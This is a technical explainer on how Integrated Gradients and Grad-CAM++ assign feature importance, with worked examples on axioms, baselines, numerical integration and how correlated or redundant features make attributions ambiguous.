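# Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++: how they assign importance, what they assume, and how correlated features mislead them

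## What a gradient attribution measures, and why correlation makes the question ambiguous

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a pixel, a blood test, a customer's income) a number for how much it contributed to the output. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ compute these numbers from a neural network's gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients for any network whose output is differentiable in its inputs. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) proposed the method of that name for convolutional networks, which are designed mainly for images.

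There is no unique way to divide one prediction among many features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a prediction gives only one equation, with as many unknowns as there are features, and that "importance" has no rigorous definition. Each method therefore adds its own conditions to pick one solution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed 105 works and concluded that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

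The difficulty is greatest when two inputs are strongly correlated. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give the example of a lender whose model predicts defaults well from inputs that include annual income and the ratio of debt to income. They put the typical correlation between these two at 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value, and retraining the model with a new random seed may change the top-ranked feature. They measured the effect on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which hold 30 measurements for each of 569 samples. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 there, and over 50 retrainings their order of importance flipped at a rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

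That figure comes from ensembles of decision trees explained with SHAP, not from a gradient method. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a game-theory measure that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could join. Each retraining also used a new split of the data, which accounts for some of the flipping. With the test set fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. Correlation is also not enough by itself to make a pair unstable. Another pair in the same data, correlated at 0.82 but clearly unequal in importance, flipped only 2% of the time.

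### The gradient as local sensitivity

A trained network is a fixed function $f$ of its features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, a network of $m$ layers is

$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

where the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are what the network learned in training, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. For a classifier, $f$ usually stands for the score of one class.

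The gradient of $f$ at an input is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and every other feature stays fixed. Holding the other features fixed causes most of the trouble with correlated features. In a linear model, the derivatives are the coefficients, which are the same at every input. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network, and gradient times feature value as a reasonable first attempt at an attribution.

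The attempt fails where the function has gone flat. Their example has one feature:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Below $x = 1$, $f(x) = x$ and the slope is 1. From $x = 1$ upwards, the ReLU is off, so $f$ stays at 1 and the slope is 0. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the only feature must be responsible for the whole increase. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so any attribution that multiplies by it is also 0. This is called saturation. Integrated Gradients avoids it by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input.

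With two features, saturation and redundancy are closely related. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network that amounts to $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. At $i_1 = i_2 = 1$, the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero. Setting either input to 0 changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1, but setting both to 0 drops the output to 0. A deletion test that removes one feature at a time therefore makes each feature look dispensable, and misses the dependence just as the gradient does.

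Even where the function is not flat, a gradient describes it only very near the input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which studies tabular data, calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs that the prediction alone did not rule out. If all one knows about the model is that it is differentiable, the gradient at a point is uninformative, because the function can change direction immediately and take any values elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative once one also knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small, which few people who look at a saliency map have checked.

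### A number for each feature, or a heatmap

Integrated Gradients assigns one signed number to each input feature, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gets 150,528 numbers. A number is positive if moving the feature from its baseline value to its actual value raised the output, on balance along the path, and negative if it lowered the output. The numbers add up to the model's output for the actual input minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

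Grad-CAM++ works further inside the network, on feature maps. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image or the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel, with high values where the filter's pattern is present and low values elsewhere. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe each map as the response to an abstract visual pattern. The patterns are edges and textures in early layers and more like parts of objects in late ones. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which Grad-CAM++ extends, uses the last convolutional layer because it combines high-level content with some remaining information about position.

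Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations in each feature map, reduce those gradients to one weight per map, and take the weighted sum of the maps. Grad-CAM gets each weight by averaging the gradients. Grad-CAM++ uses only the positive gradients and weights them separately at each location. A final ReLU sets negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include this step because they want to keep only the locations that support the class, and negative locations probably belong to other categories.

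Grad-CAM++ produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network in the Grad-CAM work, which software then enlarges and lays over the picture. The grid has 196 values, compared with 150,528 for Integrated Gradients. None is negative, so evidence against the class does not appear, and the values do not add up to the score or to a change in it. The derivatives measure sensitivity to activations in a late layer rather than to pixels. Correlation between pixels is therefore the concern for Integrated Gradients, while for Grad-CAM++ it is correlation between channels that respond to the same things.

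### Correlated, redundant and suppressor features

Two features are correlated if their values vary together in the data. For example, taller people tend to be heavier, although height only partly predicts weight. The usual correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and measures only straight-line relationships, so features with a coefficient of zero can still depend on each other.

Redundant features carry the same information about the output. *Feature Selection*, a 2016 encyclopedia entry, explains that each redundant feature is relevant on its own, but removing one does not hurt performance as long as the other stays. An extreme case is the same temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

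Attribution methods do not distinguish suppressor variables from confounders. A suppressor variable carries no information about the target by itself but still improves the prediction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. Age then gets a weight, possibly a large one, although old and young people fall ill equally often. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain that a confounder influences both the target and another feature, which gives it a real statistical association with the target.

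Redundant features make the gradient ambiguous. Suppose an ice-cream stand sells 18 more cones for each degree Celsius above freezing, which is 10 more for each degree Fahrenheit, and a model receives both readings, $C$ and $F$. It might learn any of these four linear functions.

| Model | Prediction at 20 °C (68 °F) | Derivative for $C$ | Derivative for $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18C$ | 360 | 18 | 0 |
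| $10(F - 32)$ | 360 | 0 | 10 |
| $9C + 5(F - 32)$ | 360 | 9 | 5 |
| $36C - 10(F - 32)$ | 360 | 36 | −10 |

The four models agree at every temperature, so ordinary test data cannot distinguish them. Their gradients differ, attributing the prediction to Celsius, to Fahrenheit, to both, or to Celsius with Fahrenheit appearing to reduce customer numbers. All four gradients are correct. They differ because the derivative for $C$ holds $F$ fixed, and so describes the effect of moving to an input such as 21 °C with 68 °F, which no working thermometer would produce. Such inputs are off-distribution, and the training data do not constrain the model's output on them. Which of the four models is learned depends on factors such as initialisation and regularisation (for instance, a penalty on large weights). When the features are near copies rather than exact ones, the data do favour some models over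 others, but often too weakly to identify a single model.

### Explaining the model and explaining the data

"Which feature mattered?" can mean either which inputs the model responds to or which measurements carry information about the target. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named this distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and ran an experiment for each meaning. They used two versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in a feature treated as absent. The interventional version draws a value without regard to the features that are present. The observational version uses what one would expect given those features, and so takes correlation into account.

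Chen and colleagues used loan applicants as the case where an attribution should describe the model, because someone who has been turned down wants to know what would change this bank's decision. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default, ranked the features for each applicant, and reset up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one. The observational ranking gave credit to correlated features that the model hardly used, so resetting those features barely changed the prediction.

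They used gene expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a sparse linear model and tested which ranking recovered more of the 40. This time the observational ranking did better. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so an attribution that follows the model closely will miss genes that matter in the biology. A different penalty, which makes the model share weight among correlated genes, also improved the interventional ranking. This suggests that part of the problem comes from the choice of model.

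The two readings can give completely different answers. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on health-survey data without body mass index, yet the observational values still credited body mass index because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. This credit is false as a statement about the function but sensible as a statement about the data, and it could help expose a model that relies on a protected attribute through correlated features. The other reading is equally legitimate. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) notes that if a model uses only one feature of a correlated pair, an attribution that credits only that feature is right about that model.

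The conflict mostly disappears when the features are independent. For the function $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features of mean zero, both versions return 1, 2 and 3. Sarpong and Commey state that the two ways of filling in absent features agree only under independence. Even then, the attributions reflect real relationships only if the model has learned the data well. A poor model may fail to use an informative feature or fit noise in a useless one, whether or not the features are correlated.

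Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ describe the model rather than the data. Both methods use the network, the input and, for Integrated Gradients, a baseline, but not the joint distribution of the features. Using their attributions to make a claim about the data therefore requires outside knowledge. Haufe and colleagues point out that weights which cancel noise between two correlated features would instead add up separate pieces of evidence if the features were independent. A causal claim requires still more knowledge. Entering a higher salary may well lower the risk of default that a bank's model predicts, but the model's gradient cannot show whether a pay rise would make the applicant repay.

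Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is the right aim for most uses of explainable AI. Haufe and colleagues think that explaining the function alone is not enough for what people want to do with explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding new associations. The loan experiment supports Chen and colleagues when the user wants to change the model's output. But a radiologist may distrust a model because it highlights tissue unrelated to cancer. That tissue may be a suppressor that the model uses properly, in which case an accurate account of the function would still lead the radiologist to the wrong verdict.

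## Computing Integrated Gradients and checking the result

Let $F$ be the network output to explain, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)\,da$$

As $a$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + a(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and at each point every feature has completed the same fraction $a$ of its total change. The integral is the average slope of the model's output with respect to feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's total change.

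For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole increase in the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the Integrated Gradients formula matches the Aumann–Shapley rule of 1974, which economists use to divide a project's cost among participants with different demands.

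### The procedure

1. Choose the output. For a classifier this is usually the score of the top class. It can be a probability or the raw score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The attributions come out in the same units.
2. Choose a baseline, such as a black image or a vector of zeros, and place $m$ evenly spaced inputs on the line from it to the actual input.
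3. Compute the gradient of the output at each of these inputs, and average the results feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to replacing the integral with a sum:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

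Each integration step requires one gradient computation, and the steps can run in batches. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. If the total in step 5 is off, they recommend using more integration steps.

Take $F = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0). The line consists of the points $(2a, 3a)$. The slope in $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$, which is $3a$ and averages 1.5. The slope in $x_2$ is $2a$, which averages 1. So

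$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2 \times 1.5 = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3 \times 1 = 3$$

and the total is 6, equal to $F(2,3) - F(0,0)$. The sum above evaluates the gradient at the right-hand end of each step. The slopes grow along the line, so it overshoots:

| Steps | Each attribution | Total | Excess over 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 20% |
| 20 | 3.15 | 6.3 | 5% |
| 50 | 3.06 | 6.12 | 2% |
| 300 | 3.01 | 6.02 | 0.3% |

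Even without knowing the exact answer, a reader could tell from the total of 7.2 that five steps were too few. Sampling the middle of each step instead of its end would give exactly 3 here, even with a single step, because the slopes change at a constant rate. Slopes in a real network don't change at a constant rate, but sampling the middle still often improves the result with little extra computation.

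Attributions can add up to the correct total even when each one is inaccurate, because their errors can cancel. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Using five steps gives 1.2 and −1.2, which are both off by 20% but still add up to the correct total of 0. It is safer to also double the number of steps and check whether the individual attributions change.

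### Why the attributions add up

The check in step 5 relies on completeness, which follows from the chain rule. Let $g(a) = F(x' + a(x - x'))$ be the output at fraction $a$ of the way along the line. Its rate of change is

$$g'(a) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$ on the left, which is $F(x) - F(x')$, and the sum of the attributions on the right.

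The same argument works for any smooth path and any baseline, so a matching total is evidence that the numerical integration worked, but not that the baseline or the path was a good choice.

Because of completeness, the attributions for a group of features can also be added to give the group's contribution to the score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms together contributed 46% of the score, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

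For the proof, Sundararajan and colleagues required $F$ to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere (except on a set of zero volume). Lerma and Lucas (2021) showed in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so averaging the slope gives an attribution of 0 for an increase of 1.

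Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under two stronger conditions. The first is that $F$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. Networks built from ReLU layers meet this condition. The second is that $F$ is differentiable at almost every point of the line itself. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fails the second condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It has a crease wherever $x_1 = x_2$, so its derivatives do not exist anywhere on that line.

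Software still returns a number there, but the result depends on how the programmer wrote the function. A programmer can write the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ or as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$. Common frameworks set the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, so the first version gives all the credit to $x_2$ and the second gives it all to $x_1$. Both pass the check because their credits add up to 1.

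Just off the crease, the attributions exist but are unstable. With a zero baseline, the input (1, 1.01) gives all the credit to $x_2$, while (1.01, 1) gives it all to $x_1$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that for networks with ReLU or maximum operations, there may be no limit on how fast the attributions change with the input. There is a limit if the gradient is Lipschitz continuous. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, no slope exceeds $M$, and feature $i$ has a range of width $w$, then the attribution of feature $i$ changes at a rate of at most $M + wL/2$.

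### The six axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. None of the experimental tests they considered could distinguish between a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model, and artefacts from altering the data, so they did not rely on such tests. The examples below use a baseline of zero.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
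|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at 2: Integrated Gradients gives 1, the gradient 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output at every input get the same attributions | $2x$ and $x + x$ both give 6 at $x = 3$ |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ | $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3): 3 + 3 = 6 |
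| Linearity | A weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of their attributions | At (2, 3), $x_1 x_2$ gives (3, 3) and $x_1$ gives (2, 0), so their average gives (2.5, 1.5) |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero | $x_2$ in a model that computes $x_1$ |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions | $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1): 0.19 each |

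Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the gradients of the function, and these do not depend on how a network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues give a less obvious pair of equivalent networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

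At (3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass the output back through the layers by special rules, each give the two networks different attributions. This difference matters because training may arrive at either network by chance.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues add that this is true of Integrated Gradients but not of attribution methods in general. When the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in Integrated Gradients makes the attribution of every other feature zero, so the changed feature receives the whole difference in output. Another method could assign some of that difference to unchanged features and its attributions could still add up to the correct total.

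The axioms do not always determine how to divide credit between features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two somewhat subjective.

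### Whether the axioms single out one method

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that Integrated Gradients is special, but the two claims they relied on turned out to be wrong as stated. The first was that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input that need not be straight, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. The second was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They did acknowledge that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can satisfy all the axioms too.

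Lerma and Lucas refuted the second. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Otherwise, the path can bend. For $x_1 x_2$, the path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) divides a rectangle of area 6. The area under the path is the attribution to $x_1$, and the area above it is the attribution to $x_2$. The straight line cuts the rectangle in half, so each feature gets 3. The bent path that Lerma and Lucas constructed has the coordinates $(a + a^2,\ 2a + a^2)$ in this case, and gives 3.17 to $x_1$ and 2.83 to $x_2$. Their construction gives a straight line whenever symmetry requires one, so it violates no axiom.

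They describe their path as artificial and see no reason to prefer it to the straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents a practical method that uses a path other than the straight line, and proves that this method, too, preserves symmetry.

Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the first claim. It relied on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share, but neural networks have no such restrictions. The counterexample is again $x_1 x_2$, now with baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0), and a path through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). The attributions are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. They add up to the correct change of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But the negative share makes little sense, because $x_2$ has the same value in the baseline and the input, and raising either feature never lowers the output on this square.

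The detour is a path, but it isn't monotone, because at least one feature reverses direction along it. The theorem behind the claim covers only monotone paths and averages over them. To exclude detours, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative attribution if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths, which include both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

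Singling out Integrated Gradients from the family requires further axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that each of four sets of axioms is sufficient.

| Main idea | Candidates | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
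| Proportionality | All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Monotonicity | All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| Products of powers | All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | Credit by exponent, continuity |

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions, as long as the model is converted too. This property requires the path to have the same shape for every input, which rules out the path of Lerma and Lucas.

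Proportionality requires that, when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's share be proportional to its value. For $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ at (1, 3), the output is 16, so $x_1$ gets 4 and $x_2$ gets 12. The idea comes from dividing a return among investors who pooled their money, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more natural there than in machine learning.

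Symmetric monotonicity says that if feature $i$ in one model never has a steeper slope than feature $j$ in another, anywhere between baseline and input, then $i$ must not get more credit per unit of change than $j$. The proof covers smooth functions. For networks with ReLUs, it also needs non-decreasing positivity or a version of the axiom that does not rely on derivatives.

The last set starts from products of powers. With a zero baseline, $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the credit for $x_1^{100} x_2$ and $x_2$ gets 1/101, in proportion to their exponents, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally. In the example of $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), both features got 3 because their exponents are equal, although their values differ. Continuity extends the rule to smooth functions by requiring the attributions for a function's polynomial approximations to approach those for the function itself.

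These theorems are sound, but they justify Integrated Gradients only to someone who wants the extra axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method. According to *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), a short list of axioms determines the attributions along any given smooth path, so the remaining choice is which path to use.

### What the method assumes

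Integrated Gradients assumes a meaningful baseline as well as differentiability along the line. The attributions explain the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so they can be read as explaining the prediction itself only if the baseline output is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this and using a baseline that contains no signal.

The method also assumes that the model behaves sensibly at the inputs between the baseline and the real input. The average gives a half-faded image as much weight as the real one, although the training data may not have included any half-faded images. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about Shapley values, which evaluate the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may be very unlike the training data. They suspected that this could distort the attributions. The straight-line path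 in Integrated Gradients carries the same risk. In their text models, even the baseline, a vector of zeros in place of each word, is not a valid input.

The axioms don't take the distribution of the data into account, so they treat a combination of features that never occurs the same way as a common one. Implementation invariance applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. It does not cover the four ice-cream models, whose outputs are the same only when the Celsius and Fahrenheit readings give the same temperature. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), a variant that accounts for dependence between features by using a graph of which ones cause which, needs extra conditions to satisfy some of the standard axioms and does not satisfy one of them.

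### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP. With these methods, you cannot in general conclude from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the output, or from an attribution of zero that the feature does not matter. People often draw both conclusions.

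Integrated Gradients can assign a feature the same attribution in two models that respond in opposite directions to a small change in that feature. Consider two models with one feature, where the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A is $F(x) = x$. Model B rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature's attribution is 1 in both. A small increase from $x = 1$ raises the output of A and lowers that of B.

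The theorem generalises this construction. A user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value, and is considering two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. The feature's baseline value must be more than $\delta$ from its current value. The class of possible models must include functions that follow either behaviour near the input and continue as piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

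Consider any rule that picks one of the two behaviours from the attributions alone. Its specificity is the worst-case probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem is that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 1. For any attribution value, the class contains models with that value that show each behaviour, so the value cannot be used to tell which behaviour a model has. Limiting the models' steepness does not help by itself.

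The theorem rules out a guarantee, valid for every model in a rich class, about what happens near the input. It does not apply to linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere, or to the plain gradient when the question is about sufficiently small changes. It also does not show that the attributions are wrong. In the example, 1 correctly describes the change from baseline to input for both models. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and linearity.

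A worst case over all possible models might not matter for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways, first with random models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. The calculation uses baselines that average zero but vary widely, so the result does not carry over directly to a single baseline.

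They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and posed two questions about individual features: whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responds to the feature at all. They determined the correct answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range and observing the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, where the questions concerned single pixels, no method did much better than chance. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of minimum values generally worked better than one of zeros, but nothing known in advance would have shown which to choose.

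These results are a reason not to use Integrated Gradients to tell a loan applicant which way to change a figure, or to conclude that a model ignores a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. Suppose we want to test whether moving one feature by up to 5% can shift the output by 1%, and we know the output cannot change faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features that may change together takes about 20,000 trials for the same reliability.

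This theorem makes no assumption about whether the features are independent. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result that does depend on correlation. A single group of correlated features is enough to make feature-by-feature attribution fail, even for very simple functions, but attributions to whole groups of features can still work.

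## Choosing the baseline and the path

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between two outputs, so changing the baseline changes what there is to explain. For $F = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3), three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Rise to explain | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
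| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All three rows are correct. In the last row, $x_1$ already has its final value at the baseline, so $x_2$ accounts for the whole rise.

The zero in that row comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore get no attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale. The network recognised the whale with high confidence, but the attributions left out the black parts of its body. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. The paper also gives a medical example, a patient with a blood sugar of zero, which would be fatal. A good model would rate the patient as high-risk because of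 that reading, but with a baseline of zeros the reading would get an attribution of zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output for the baseline is near zero, but an unsuitable baseline can pass this check. They point out that someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If the altered picture were used as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, it would pass, but the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

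### What each baseline compares the input with

Most networks cannot accept an input with a gap in it, so the user has to represent missing information with some value. The meaning of the attributions depends on which of the usual values the user chooses.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image or zeros | Why this output and not the one for black or zero? | One run | No credit for black pixels or zero values |
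| Mean of each feature | How does this case differ from the average one? | One run, plus the means | No credit for average values, and the average case may be impossible |
| Blurred copy of the input | What does the fine detail add? | One run, plus a choice of blur width | Little credit inside smooth areas |
| Uniform random noise | What does this image add to random pixels? | Several runs, to average out chance | Speckles, and patterns that the noise creates |
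| Maximum distance | What changes if every pixel moves from the far end of its range? | One run | The baseline still shows the outline of the object |
| Contrasting example | Why this decision and not that one? | One run, plus finding the example | Credit for incidental differences |
| Average over training examples | Why does the output differ from the average output? | Hundreds of samples | Credit for irrelevant background |

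The meaning of an all-zero baseline depends on the type of input and how it was prepared. Many pipelines standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero represents the mean. Photographs are commonly prepared the same way, one colour channel at a time. An array of zeros is then a uniform greyish picture, and black has values around −2. A user who passes in zeros but reports a black baseline has described a different calculation from the one they ran. For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues explain that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros can represent an unimportant word.

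If the baseline is the mean, income gets zero attribution for a loan applicant with an average income. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used a mean baseline on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection whose states circle around two lobes. All three variables got little attribution near the centre, where the state is close to the mean. The mean can also be a state that never occurs, which is common when there are many variables. For example, if 30% of applicants own a home, the mean for home ownership is 0.3, but each applicant's value is either 0 or 1.

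Each of the other constructed baselines for images avoids one problem but introduces another. A blurred copy keeps the colours and removes the detail, but a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so it gets little credit. Random noise isn't biased towards any colour, but some noise pixels will match the image by chance, and those pixels get no credit. The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to whichever end of its range is further away, so no pixel can match. But this turns dark pixels white and light pixels black, and Sturmfels and colleagues object that the resulting image contains too much information about the original to represent missing information.

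When the question is why a model chose one outcome over another, a good baseline is an example that received the other outcome. If a bank's model rejected one applicant and accepted a similar one, the accepted applicant is a natural baseline for explaining the difference. Features that the two share get zero, as they should, because they cannot explain why the decisions differed. This is harder with photographs, since two pictures also differ in background, lighting and pose. *GANMEX* therefore uses a generative network to produce a baseline from the other class that resembles the input.

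### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over baselines drawn from a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; a \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)\right]$$

To compute it, we draw a training example $x'$ and a random fraction $a$ between 0 and 1. We take the gradient at the point a fraction $a$ of the way from $x'$ to the input, and multiply it by $x_i - x'_i$. We repeat this with new draws and average the results. The attributions should add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over $D$. If the three baselines in the first table are equally likely, the attributions are 1.67 and 4. Their total is 5.67, which is 6 minus the average baseline output of 0.33.

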